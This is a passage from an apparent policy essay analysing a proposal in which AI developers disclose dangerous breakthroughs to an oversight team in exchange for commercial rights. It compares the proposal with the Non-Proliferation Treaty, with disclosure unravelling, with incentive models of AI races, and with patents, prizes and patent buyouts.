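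Some honest developers will turn it down as well. If a developer believes that a visit carries a 10% risk of leaking an advance worth 100, it expects to lose 13 in all by accepting. Both cheats and developers who don't trust the inspectors refuse, and the team can't tell them apart using the menu alone.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence

Governments have tried a related bargain with nuclear technology. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. Article IV commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The treaty requires restraint, which is more than a rights-for-disclosure bargain requires, but it shows which states such an offer can win over.

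Stafford and Trager describe how the offer came about. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many other states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, including several that US intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved a version with the sharing provisions in June 1968.

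The historian Swango (2014) denies that states renounced weapons under the NPT in exchange for civilian technology. In Stafford and Trager's summary, Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. The lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) similarly distinguish the NPT from Atoms for Peace, the earlier US programme of civilian nuclear cooperation, because the two had different security aims. Yet Swango also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join without something in return.

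Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that the trade became effective later, after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers would help only states that joined non-proliferation agreements. In case studies of how states decided whether to join, Gibbons finds that access to nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them.

Swango and Gibbons could both be right. If a state could get reactors without signing the treaty, the promise in Article IV gave it little reason to sign. States had more reason to join once suppliers turned non-members away. Similarly, an oversight team's offer would give a developer little reason to disclose a breakthrough if the developer could get exclusivity or a licence without disclosing it.

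Some statistical evidence favours Swango's view of what suppliers wanted. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000 and found very little support for the idea that norms and non-proliferation explain who supplied whom. But nearly half of that period came before the suppliers changed their terms in 1974, and a supplier with other motives can still insist that its customers join the treaty.

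A more serious objection is that the reward may help states build weapons. *Spreading Temptation*, also by Fuhrmann, reports that states receiving peaceful nuclear assistance are more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they face security threats. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology are an important cause of proliferation. Stafford and Trager also cite Brown and Kaplow (2014) as evidence that technical assistance makes weapons programmes more likely.

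Part of this link may exist because governments already thinking about a bomb have a good reason to ask for a reactor. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann also found that states that had joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Assistance may therefore have drawn many states into the treaty while making a few of them more dangerous.

This danger is smaller when the reward is a commercial right, because the developer learns nothing new from being allowed to sell a product. The danger returns if the team rewards the developer with computing power or other developers' reports. The developer could also use the income from exclusivity to fund its next secret project.

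### States that accepted and states that cheated

Egypt looks like a state that accepted the offer. According to Siracusa, in *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, it apparently began a weapons programme in the 1960s, gave it up in the 1970s and planned to seek nuclear power instead. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important factor. But the United States later tried and failed to get Egypt to adopt the Model Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement, according to *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of a later book by Gibbons.

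Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors visit the sites it declared, while it worked towards a bomb elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the scale of the secret programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no monitoring, and Trager says it violated the treaty on a large scale.

Other states gave up or avoided nuclear weapons for reasons largely unrelated to civilian assistance. Siracusa notes that Canada had the materials and the science in 1945 but decided it didn't need a bomb, so it resembles the cautious developer that would have disclosed its breakthroughs without being offered commercial rights. Taiwan stopped its weapons program under strong US pressure. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* suggests that the United States can persuade a country to give up making nuclear fuel if that country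 believes its relationship with Washington is at stake.

Historians also disagree about individual cases. Stafford and Trager list Ukraine with Egypt as a country that civilian assistance helped to convince. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* is more sceptical that such assistance convinced the former Soviet republics, which had inherited weapons they couldn't maintain and were offered generous Western economic aid. It attributes South Africa's dismantling of six weapons mainly to a change of regime.

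About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. The treaty's reward doesn't explain all of this restraint, because some countries needed no reward and others gave in to pressure. The reward probably mattered most for states that had some interest in a bomb but more interest in something the suppliers could withhold.

### Why converting the others still helps

The bargain can make determined actors easier to find even if none of them accept it. Suppose two of 20 developers are determined, and the team can thoroughly investigate four developers a year. If it picks them at random, each determined developer has a 20% chance of being investigated that year.

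If 16 of the 18 other developers sign, only four refuse, and two of those are determined. A refusal raises the chance that a developer is determined from 10% to 50%. The team can investigate all four. If its investigations always find a hidden project, the fine needed to deter the developer in the earlier example falls from 1,420 to 284.

Focusing investigations on developers that refuse the bargain works only if the determined ones refuse. If they sign and cheat, the only two refusers are honest developers that distrust the team, and the investigators spend their time on the wrong people. The team therefore has to reserve some of its investigations for developers that have signed.

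It also depends on the team knowing who the developers are. A state laboratory in a closed country, or a small group that rents computing power under a false name, doesn't appear on the list of refusers.

A few companies that refuse the bargain may be enough to undo its benefit if they sell to others. Trager gives the example of companies that make DNA to order. Most of them follow voluntary guidelines for screening customers and sequences, but a customer with bad intentions can go to one that doesn't, so converting 90% of these companies could leave the danger almost unchanged.

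Widespread acceptance can still hinder those who refuse. Trager argues that bans on biological weapons are useful despite violations by states, partly because scientists could not admit to working on such weapons. A determined AI developer might similarly struggle to hire good researchers if reporting were normal everywhere else. Trager concedes that nobody can be sure which weapons states would have built without the bans.

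### When silence gives a developer away

Under some conditions, developers would disclose without any reward because silence would look suspicious. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed this for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Economists call this result unravelling.

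Suppose five laboratories each have a breakthrough, with danger scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The team knows that each laboratory has a breakthrough but not which laboratory has which score. A laboratory can prove its score or say nothing, and the team restricts each laboratory in proportion to how dangerous the team expects its breakthrough to be.

1. If all five stay silent, the team assumes the average, 50. The laboratories with scores of 0 and 25 do better by proving them.
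2. The average among the silent is now 75, so the laboratory with a score of 50 also reports.
3. The average rises to 87.5, and the laboratory with a score of 75 reports too.
4. Only the most dangerous laboratory is still silent, and its silence tells the team its score.

The result holds only if reporting is little burden, the laboratory can prove what it says, and the team can act on its suspicions. Most importantly, the team must know that there is something to report.

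An AI breakthrough often fails this last condition. Suppose only one laboratory in ten has made a breakthrough, with a danger score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. The other nine have nothing to report and cannot prove it. If everyone stays silent, the team's estimate of each laboratory's danger is 0.1 × 60 = 6. A laboratory that reports a breakthrough raises its own estimate to at least 20, so none reports.

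Outside evidence can start the unravelling again. A laboratory might have bought an unusual amount of computing power or suddenly stopped publishing. The table shows what happens as the team becomes more confident that there is a breakthrough:

| Chance that the laboratory has a breakthrough | Scores that it would report | Scores that it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
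| 50% | 20 | 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| 90% | 20, 40, 60 | 80, 100 |

Even at 90%, the two most dangerous breakthroughs stay hidden, because a silent laboratory may still have found nothing. Suspicion alone leads laboratories to disclose the mildest advances first, so a team that relies on it needs very good outside evidence to learn of the most dangerous ones.

Signing the bargain is different because everyone can see who has signed. A developer with nothing to hide can prove it by accepting inspections, which puts pressure on others to do the same. The pressure is weaker if many honest developers also have reasons to refuse.

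### Rewards or sanctions?

The team still has to decide how to divide its effort between rewarding developers that cooperate and punishing those that don't. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a model of an AI race. The model covers safety precautions, not disclosure, and the developers themselves do the rewarding and punishing.

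Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. If the prize is large enough, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster | With s = 1.5 | What happens without incentives |
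|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Developers are unsafe, and on average they gain from it |
| Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Developers are unsafe, though all would do better if all were safe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Developers choose to be safe |

Incentives are needed only in the middle range. A developer can give up some of its own speed to punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, or to reward a safe rival by helping it go faster.

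In the middle range, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do. Punishment can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. If it is strong enough to stop the target altogether, safe behaviour has the advantage across the whole middle range.

A reward has to add more speed to the recipient than it takes from the rewarder. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 to add 3 to a safe rival's speed, rewarding has the advantage over being unsafe at any risk above 44%, compared with 78% for safe behaviour without rewards. But safe developers that never reward anyone do better still, because they receive the help without giving up any speed of their own. Rewarders therefore stay rare, although they help safe behaviour to spread. An oversight team with its own budget would avoid this problem.

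When a technology's risk is low, very efficient punishment makes developers too cautious and slows useful innovation, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is. Sanctions may be stronger when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

The warning about excessive caution needs some care because, in the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. That is how a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If outsiders bear much of the harm, safety becomes worthwhile for everyone, and sanctions make sense, at far lower levels of risk.

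Sanctions are also easier to apply in the model than against a determined actor. In the model, each developer sees whether its rival was unsafe and punishes it in the next round, but a determined actor hides its unsafe behavior. Rewards don't depend on catching anyone, because a developer that wants one has to provide the evidence itself.

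## How does the bargain compare with patents?

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. In exchange, the inventor has to publish a description of the invention. US law requires this description to be in "full, clear, concise and exact terms" that would enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, which lawyers call the enablement requirement.

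In Kewanee Oil v. Bicron (1974), the US Supreme Court described 17 years of exclusive use, the patent term at the time, as a "high price" for disclosure. The Court also allowed states to keep protecting trade secrets. An inventor can therefore keep an invention secret instead of patenting it and still sue someone who steals it, though not a rival who discovers it independently or works it out from the product.

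### Paying for invention or paying for disclosure

Denicolò and Franzoni (2003), in *The contract theory of patents*, distinguish two justifications that courts give for patents. Under the reward theory, patents reward successful research to encourage more of it. Under the contract theory, an inventor gets a patent in exchange for describing an invention that would otherwise stay secret.

A rights-for-disclosure bargain is closer to the contract theory of patents, because the oversight team wants to hear about advances that developers are making anyway and may not want to encourage more of them.

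Denicolò and Franzoni isolate the contract theory by assuming that inventions happen by luck, so patents can't encourage research. Each inventor only chooses between a patent and secrecy. The public gains from disclosure when an inventor was barely willing to patent. But the law gives every invention the same term, so inventors whose secrets would soon have come out get more protection than they needed.

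Suppose three inventions earn the same amount each year, ignoring interest, and their inventors could keep them secret for 5, 10 and 20 years. A ten-year patent attracts the first two inventors but gives the first five unnecessary years of monopoly. A 20-year patent attracts all three but gives the first two a total of 25 unnecessary years. Denicolò and Franzoni conclude that the best term balances these effects and is shorter when inventions are larger. They also find that disclosure adds less when firms compete intensely, so a smaller share of inventions should get patents in that case.

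The oversight team had a similar problem when it couldn't tell leaders from other developers and had to give most of them more than necessary. But it may do better than a patent office. If three laboratories have already reported similar methods in confidence, the team knows that a fourth laboratory's secret won't last long and can offer it rights for a shorter time.

### Who learns about the advance

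| | Patent | Rights-for-disclosure bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Anyone who reads it | The oversight team |
| When | Usually 18 months after the application | Before the developer deploys, sells or publishes anything |
| How complete the account must be | Enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention | Enough for the team to check for danger |
| Who judges it | A patent examiner, then a court if someone challenges it | The team, which can run its own tests |
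| What the right excludes | Others' use of the invention, even if they thought of it independently | Whatever the terms specify; a licence to deploy may exclude nobody |

A patent application can disclose more than an oversight team needs and still leave out the risks. The applicant has to explain how the invention works, but not what harm it could do. An application may therefore describe a training method well enough for a rival to copy it without mentioning that the resulting model can break into a power grid.

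Patent examiners also work mostly from documents. US applicants may include "prophetic examples", which describe the expected results of experiments that nobody has run. An oversight team could ask to test the model itself.

A patent doesn't give its owner permission to sell anything. A drug company with a patent still needs a regulator's approval, and an AI developer with one might still need a licence to deploy. A government could therefore offer that licence as a reward for early disclosure, even to developers that already have patents.

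The most important difference is that patents are published. The oversight team can read them, but so can rivals and anyone who wants to misuse the advance. A confidential report avoids most of that danger, but it also loses most of the spillover, which is the benefit to people who build on someone else's idea.

Suppose publishing a method would let others develop improvements worth $50 million, but might also help someone carry out an attack costing $10 billion. Publication is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the attack by less than half a percentage point. Most inventions pose no such risk, and keeping them confidential would lose the value of the improvements without preventing any harm. This is a good reason to limit the bargain to advances that could be dangerous.

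Confidentiality also leads to duplicated work. *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2008) argues that patents have an advantage over secrecy when rivals would otherwise spend money rediscovering the same thing. Secrecy can do better if inventors license their secrets to those rivals and recover the full savings, but evidence suggests that such licences are uncommon. Under a confidential bargain, five laboratories might each run the same risky experiment because the team has promised each of them not to tell the others.

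### Why inventors patent small advances and hide large ones

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a firm that has found a cheaper way to make a product. A rival sells the same product and doesn't know how low the firm's costs have become. The firm decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal. The rival can then stay with the old method or copy what the firm has revealed, at the risk of paying damages if there is a patent.

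The firm wants the rival to know that its costs are low, because the rival will then produce less. But it can prove this only by revealing some of its method, which lowers the rival's costs as well. How it deals with this depends on the size of the advance:

- **Small advance:** The rival would gain too little from copying to risk paying damages. The firm patents the method and reveals all of it.
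- **Medium advance:** The rival copies whatever the firm reveals, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee. The firm patents the method but reveals only part of it.
- **Large advance:** If patents are weak, the firm does without one and relies mainly on secrecy. By giving up the damages, it shows the rival that its advance is large and can then reveal less of the method.

The patent's strength, g, is the chance that a court finds infringement multiplied by the share of the rival's revenue it would impose as a royalty. If the chance is 20% and the royalty is 50%, g is 10%.

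The table applies Anton and Yao's formulas to a product that costs 50 to make by the old method, in a market where nobody would pay more than 100.

| Expected damages, g | Firm patents and reveals everything if it saves | Firm patents and reveals part if it saves | Firm chooses secrecy if it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Less than 1.1 | 1.1 to 5.9 | More than 5.9 |
| 10% | Less than 5.4 | 5.4 to 22.8 | More than 22.8 |

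When g is 10%, a firm that has cut its costs by 15 patents the method and reveals enough for the rival to save 9.7. A firm that has cut its costs by 40 doesn't patent and reveals enough for the rival to save 14. If it had patented, it would have had to reveal enough for the rival to save 21.

If g is above one-third, every firm in the model takes out a patent, though many still reveal only part of their method. The model also has equilibria in which firms switch to secrecy only for larger advances, but the firms with the largest advances prefer the equilibrium in the table.

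Ford's assembly line may be an example of a large advance that a firm only partly revealed. Between 1913 and 1915, the company let journalists write in detail about processes it had not patented. Their articles filled a 440-page book but left out some of what a competitor would have needed. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to know how low its costs were.

This selection problem is especially serious for breakthroughs. A patent system that collects thousands of modest inventions can do a lot of good even if it misses a few big ones. An oversight team that did the same would learn about minor efficiency gains but miss the advances most likely to be dangerous.

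Confidential disclosure reduces the problem because it lowers a rival's costs only if the report leaks. But leaders are still the hardest developers to persuade.

Anton and Yao leave out some things that might make secrecy less attractive. In their model, the rival does no research of its own, but in the United States a real rival might invent and patent what the firm has kept secret. Denicolò and Franzoni (2004), in *Patents, secrets, and the first inventor defense*, argue that the law should let later inventors patent the invention and exclude the first inventor from using it, as long as the patent term is well chosen.

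An oversight team could adopt the same rule and give the commercial right to whoever reports first, even if another developer already had the advance in secret. This would put pressure on developers with close rivals to report. For the leader in the earlier example, secrecy was worth $94 million and disclosure $73.2 million. The leader would prefer to report only if the rule raised its chance of losing the market from 6% to about 27%, and it may have no rival close enough for that to happen.

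### How firms protect their inventions

In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers of US manufacturing research laboratories and received 1,478 replies (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). They asked what share of recent innovations each method had effectively protected. The averages below cover about 1,100 laboratories and exclude the smallest businesses.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
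|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |

Patents were least effective for processes, which is discouraging for AI because a training method is a process. Cohen and colleagues point out that outsiders see less of a process than of a product, so infringement is harder to detect. In semiconductors, secrecy was effective for 57.5% of new processes and patents for only 23.3%. Patents were more effective in some other industries, including drugs, where they were effective for about half of new products.

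The survey also asked why firms had decided against patenting their most recent unpatented invention. For 24%, the main reason was how much they would have to disclose. Nearly the same share mainly worried that rivals could legally invent around the patent.

These results are consistent with Anton and Yao's model but don't test its main prediction, because the survey didn't record how large each innovation was. It also counted innovations without weighting them by value. Cohen and colleagues note that patents might effectively protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations, but that tenth could account for 90% of the total value.

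The survey is also more than 30 years old, and attitudes can change quickly. In a comparable survey from 1983, secrecy was not among the two most effective protections for new products in any of 33 industries. By 1994, it was in the top two in 24 of them. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time as the Americans rated secrecy lowest of the main forms of protection.

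Firms often patent for reasons other than protecting a particular invention, such as blocking rivals from patenting something similar, having something to trade in licensing negotiations, or discouraging lawsuits. A laboratory with hundreds of AI patents may therefore still keep its best methods secret.

### How much do people learn from patents?

Until late 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act then required it to publish most new applications after 18 months. An applicant can still avoid early publication by giving up patent protection abroad.

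Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used this change to measure the effects of publication. They compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions, so differences in the quality of inventions couldn't explain the results. The European office already published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed the timing only for the US patent in each pair.

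The 2022 working paper by Hegde and colleagues covers 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003. After the change, later patents cited the US patents 14.7% more often over ten years, and the average wait for citations fell by at least a quarter. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, and very similar inventions became less common. This suggests that firms wasted less effort duplicating one another's research.

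Opponents of the law, including 26 Nobel laureates, argued that early publication would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions. Hegde and colleagues found no sign of this. Firms in fields where patents had taken longest to be published increased their research spending the most, by about 4% for every 16 months of faster publication. The law had reduced the risk to inventors by letting them claim royalties for use of an invention between publication and the grant of the patent.

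Publication also helped inventors find customers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that, after the change, biomedical firms licensed their inventions about ten months sooner.

Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, because an inventor can cite a patent without having learned much from it. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, does not rely on citations alone. It studies the US patent office's expansion of its library network between 1975 and 1997, before the internet, when people usually had to visit a library to read patents. Patent rights apply nationwide, as the paper points out, so a new library made patents easier to read in one region without changing anyone's legal rights.

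In the 2021 version of their study, Furman and colleagues found that patenting near a new library rose by 8–20% compared with similar regions. Inventors drew more on ideas from elsewhere, and the effect was strongest in technologies whose patents were most informative. In an earlier version, they reported that the effect disappeared once the internet arrived, as expected if access to the patent texts caused it.

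A confidential bargain gives up these benefits. The same studies also support keeping dangerous advances confidential, because people with bad intentions can learn from patents too. Hegde and colleagues found that publication had the largest effect in fields where applicants most often avoided it. Others may therefore stand to learn the most from the advances that developers most want to hide.

But many patents are hard to learn from. Chien complains in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* that the average patent consists of legalese and vague language. For *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), Ouellette surveyed nanotechnology researchers, who might be expected to find patents useful. According to her summary for IPWatchdog (2013), many of those who read patents found them useful, but only 38% thought the ones they had read were reproducible. Ouellette and some former colleagues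 also examined several nanotechnology patents and found useful information that was missing from scientific papers, but many of the patents seemed to lack details needed to reproduce the invention.

Ouellette and Reinecke (2026), in *Examining Patent Disclosures*, partly blame patent offices. Examiners don't check descriptions thoroughly enough, so they sometimes grant patents to applicants who haven't explained how to make the invention work. The owners can then block later inventors who figure out how to make it work.

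A patent can reveal that an approach works without including enough detail for a reader to copy it. This is a problem when the advance is dangerous, because the patent helps rivals without giving an oversight team enough detail to judge the risk.

An oversight team that judged reports only on paper could make the same mistake as patent examiners. A developer might describe a promising method vaguely, receive exclusivity, and enforce it against a rival that later got the method to work. The team should therefore test an advance before granting any right that excludes other developers.

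### Could a patent protect an AI training method?

The laboratory in the running example would first have to show that its training method is the kind of thing US law allows people to patent. The law excludes abstract ideas, and the Supreme Court held in Alice v. CLS Bank (2014) that carrying out such an idea on an ordinary computer is not enough to make it patentable. In Recentive Analytics v. Fox (2025), an appeals court rejected patents that applied generic machine learning to scheduling events and television broadcasts.

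The laboratory has a better case because it has improved the training itself. Later in 2025, in Ex parte Desjardins, a patent office panel overturned a ruling that a Google DeepMind training method was ineligible for a patent. The method lets a model learn new tasks without losing its skill at old ones. But courts don't have to follow the panel, so the laboratory could publish its method, receive a patent and then lose it in court.

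Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a rival can use the method unseen in its own data centre. If the chance of proving infringement is 4% and the royalty is 50%, g is 2%. In the example based on Anton and Yao's model, a firm would then choose secrecy for any advance that cut costs by more than about 12%. The laboratory's method cuts the cost of computing by 90%, far above that threshold, although the comparison is rough because the model concerns the cost of each unit and training is mostly a one-off expense.

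An oversight team could improve patent enforcement if every developer had to describe its methods to the team in confidence. Raising the chance of proving infringement to 70% would raise g to 35%, enough for every firm in Anton and Yao's model to choose a patent. But developers would be giving the team evidence that others could use against them in court, so some would report less. Laboratories that had discovered the same method independently would also have to pay the patent holder.

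Patents are also slow. Half of the US applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to become patents, according to a working paper by Hegde and colleagues. *Forced Out of the Closet*, a study of US patents from 1976 to 1996, found that major inventions took longer than others. Examination times have changed since then, but even publication at 18 months is late for an AI advance.

Suppose again that an advance earns half as much each year as it did the year before. It has made about 65% of its lifetime earnings by the time the office publishes the application, and 89% after 38 months. If the final patent closely matches the published application, the laboratory can also claim royalties for the period between publication and grant. The patent then covers about 35% of lifetime earnings, compared with 75% for a two-year right that starts on the day of the report.

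The delay is worse for an oversight team, which wants to know about an advance before anyone deploys it. A government could let the team read AI patent applications on the day they are filed, while they are still confidential. It can already use secrecy orders to stop the publication of some inventions. This access would provide early warnings at little expense, but only about advances that developers had chosen to patent.

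Patents are more useful for AI hardware and for features that outsiders can see in a product, because the owner is more likely to spot a copy.

The team could recover some of the lost spillover by publishing confidential reports once they are no longer dangerous. If earnings halve each year, publication after three years would put at most 12.5% of an advance's lifetime earnings at risk, so the developer wouldn't need much extra compensation. The safe delay would depend on the danger. After three years, a method for training models cheaply may be common knowledge, while a way to attack a power grid might still work.

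## How does the bargain compare with prizes?

A prize is a payment for reaching a target that a sponsor has announced. In 2006, for example, Netflix promised $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016, *Contests for Experimentation*).

Unlike a patent, a prize can reward an inventor without creating a monopoly. Suppose a drug costs $1 a dose to make and sells for $20 under patent. A patient who would pay at most $10 goes without it. If the government pays the inventor a prize instead, any manufacturer can make the drug and the price falls to about $1.

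In *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) analyse a general scheme of this kind, in which the government pays innovators, perhaps according to sales, and each innovation immediately enters the public domain. They conclude that patents and copyrights have no fundamental advantage over such rewards, although the government needs a lot of information to set the payments.

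They also find that letting innovators choose between a reward and an exclusive right is better than offering the right alone. If the government offers 50 for a certain kind of invention, an inventor whose patent would earn 40 takes the money, and the public gets the invention at cost price, while an inventor whose patent would earn 80 keeps the patent. The menu of cash and exclusivity described earlier would give developers a similar choice.

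### What a sponsor must know

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents and prizes with research contracts, which pay for the work itself. The choice depends largely on who knows what. A contract suits a sponsor that knows what it wants and roughly how to get it. A sponsor that knows what it wants but not how to get it can offer a prize and let anyone try. A patent requires neither kind of knowledge, because inventors choose their own projects and customers decide what the results are worth.

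Kremer (1998) reports in *Patent Buyouts* that Wright's main reservation about prizes is that governments often don't know what an invention would be worth, or even that it is possible, until someone has made it. An oversight team is in that position with the laboratory's training method. It could offer a prize for matching a certain test score with a tenth of the computing power, but only if it had thought of that target. Under a rights-for-disclosure bargain, the developer can report something nobody had imagined, and the team judges it afterwards.

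Even a well-chosen target can be too rigid. The Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that would suit developing countries. Kremer objects that such prizes don't allow trade-offs between aspects of performance. If the rules set a time limit, for instance, a slightly slower test would fail even if it were much more accurate.

A sponsor can avoid these problems by setting the reward after seeing the invention, but it may be tempted to underpay. In 1802 South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid, and had Whitney arrested. A new legislature reversed the decision in 1804.

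Fixed rewards can also attract useless inventions. Kremer imagines General Motors sticking a worthless piece of metal onto a Chevrolet and claiming a reward because the car sold well.

### Finding a price by auction

Kremer's patent buyout is a way to pay inventors afterwards without having officials set the price. One precedent is Louis Daguerre's photographic process, which he had failed to sell for 200,000 francs. In 1839 the French government bought the patent in exchange for annual pensions of 6,000 francs for Daguerre and 4,000 for his partner. It then made the process free to use everywhere except England. Within months, translators had put Daguerre's manual into a dozen languages.

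A buyout under Kremer's proposal works like this:

1. The inventor patents the invention, asks for a buyout and pays for the auction.
2. Other firms study the patent and submit sealed bids. If the highest bidder has to buy it, the price is the second-highest bid.
3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, which is the profit it would bring an owner.
4. The government offers the inventor that value multiplied by a fixed markup.
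5. The inventor accepts the offer or keeps the patent.
6. If the inventor accepts, the government draws lots. It puts most patents in the public domain but sells a few to the highest bidder.

Suppose the top three bids are $100 million, $90 million and $80 million, and the highest bid is usually 1.25 times the third. The government estimates the private value at $100 million. With a markup of 2, it pays the inventor $200 million. If it sells one patent in ten, it gets back $9 million on average.

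The random sale gives firms a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. If they knew they would never have to buy, they could bid any amount. With a one-in-ten chance of a sale, a firm that bids 150 for a patent worth 100 risks beating a rival's bid of 130, having to pay that 130, and losing 30.

The markup pays for benefits that a patent owner can't capture. Kremer cites evidence that society's return on research is at least twice the private return. Counting the people whom monopoly prices exclude raises the ratio to 2.5. If a quarter of research spending goes to duplicating existing products, the ratio for original research is about 3.3. Kremer mostly uses 2, to be cautious.

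The markup also helps when inventors know more than bidders. Suppose a patent is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and only the inventor knows the value. Without a markup, bids would fall to zero for the same reason that the team's average-price offer drove away the best reports earlier. With a markup of 2, a bid of 50 becomes an offer of 100, which every inventor would accept.

A markup of 2 would bring those reports back too. The secrets were worth 10, 40 and 100 to their developers, an average of 50, so the team would offer 100 per report and attract all three. But the reports were worth only 60 on average to the team, so it would overpay by an average of 40. A markup this large makes sense only if the public gains much more from a report than the developer loses.

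Kremer considers collusion perhaps the chief problem. If the inventor in the auction example bribes three firms to bid 200 each, the government's offer rises from 200 to 500. The firm that might have to buy the patent faces an expected loss of only 10, so a small bribe could earn the inventor 300. Basing the price on the third-highest bid at least forces the inventor to bribe three firms. The government could also sell the patent to a bidder it suspects of collusion, at the price that bidder offered.

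An inventor can also earn more by splitting an invention into two patents. Suppose each half is worth 10 alone and the two together are worth 100. Once one half is free to use, the other is worth 90, so bidders who expect both halves to become free bid 90 for each. If the government pays twice the bid, it spends 360 on a pair worth 200 to society. Kremer would have the government buy such patents only as a set. An oversight team should similarly treat closely related reports as one advance, or developers will divide their breakthroughs to collect several rewards.

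### Could bidders price an advance they must not see?

Kremer recommends trying buyouts on medicines first. Trials of drugs give bidders a lot of information, many firms can make most of them, and patents protect drugs well. Kremer says auctions don't suit industries with too few bidders or ineffective patents, and a secret training method has both problems.

The best-informed bidders would be rival laboratories, and showing them the method would destroy the secrecy that makes it valuable. If they bid without seeing it, they could do little more than guess why the developer wanted to sell. The lottery is also dangerous, because it gives the method either to one rival or to everyone.

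The team could instead auction a small share of the income from the method. If investors bid 5 for 5% of that income, they value the whole at about 100. Investors would need test results and sales forecasts but no explanation of the method, and a random sale would give them only money. The auction would still reveal that the team had made a breakthrough, and investors with so little information would probably bid low.

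Another possibility is to wait for sales figures before setting the payment. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* models such a buyout and accounts for the risk that innovators will inflate their sales to get a bigger payment. For an AI developer, the easiest way to increase sales might be to release a model widely before anyone has finished checking it.

None of these methods measures danger. A team might want to buy a discovery to keep it out of use, but bids based on profit wouldn't show whether that was worth the money. If a rival is six months from the same discovery, the purchase keeps it out of use for at most six months. A government that regularly paid twice the market value for dangerous discoveries would encourage developers to look for more of them.

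An official body can set the price when bidders can't inspect the invention, although the auction was meant to avoid having officials set prices. Kremer mentions the US Patent Compensation Board, which pays the developers of atomic-energy innovations with military value.

### When to announce a success

A sponsor must also decide what to tell contestants about one another's progress. In the model by Halac and colleagues, the sponsor wants one success and doesn't know whether the innovation is possible. Contestants become more pessimistic when they fail or learn that others have failed.

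In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested the theory with two contestants who could each make up to two attempts. The prize was 40, each attempt cost 6, and there was an 80% chance that the innovation was possible. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to a contestant whose first attempt failed, assuming that an unsuccessful rival also tries again. In the public contest, both contestants know that both have failed.

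| Chance that an attempt succeeds, if the innovation is possible | Public results, winner takes all | Hidden results, winner takes all | Hidden results, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

In the bottom row, two failures reduce the chance that the innovation is possible from 80% to 20%. With public results, another attempt is then worth less than it costs. If results are hidden, a contestant who has failed still sees a 37.5% chance that the rival succeeded, which would mean that the innovation is possible and that equal sharing leaves half the prize to win. That chance makes another attempt worthwhile.

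Hiding results doesn't help if the winner takes everything, because a rival's success means there is no prize left. In the top row, one round of failures is weaker evidence about whether the innovation is possible, so the full prize matters more than protection from bad news, and the public contest does slightly better.

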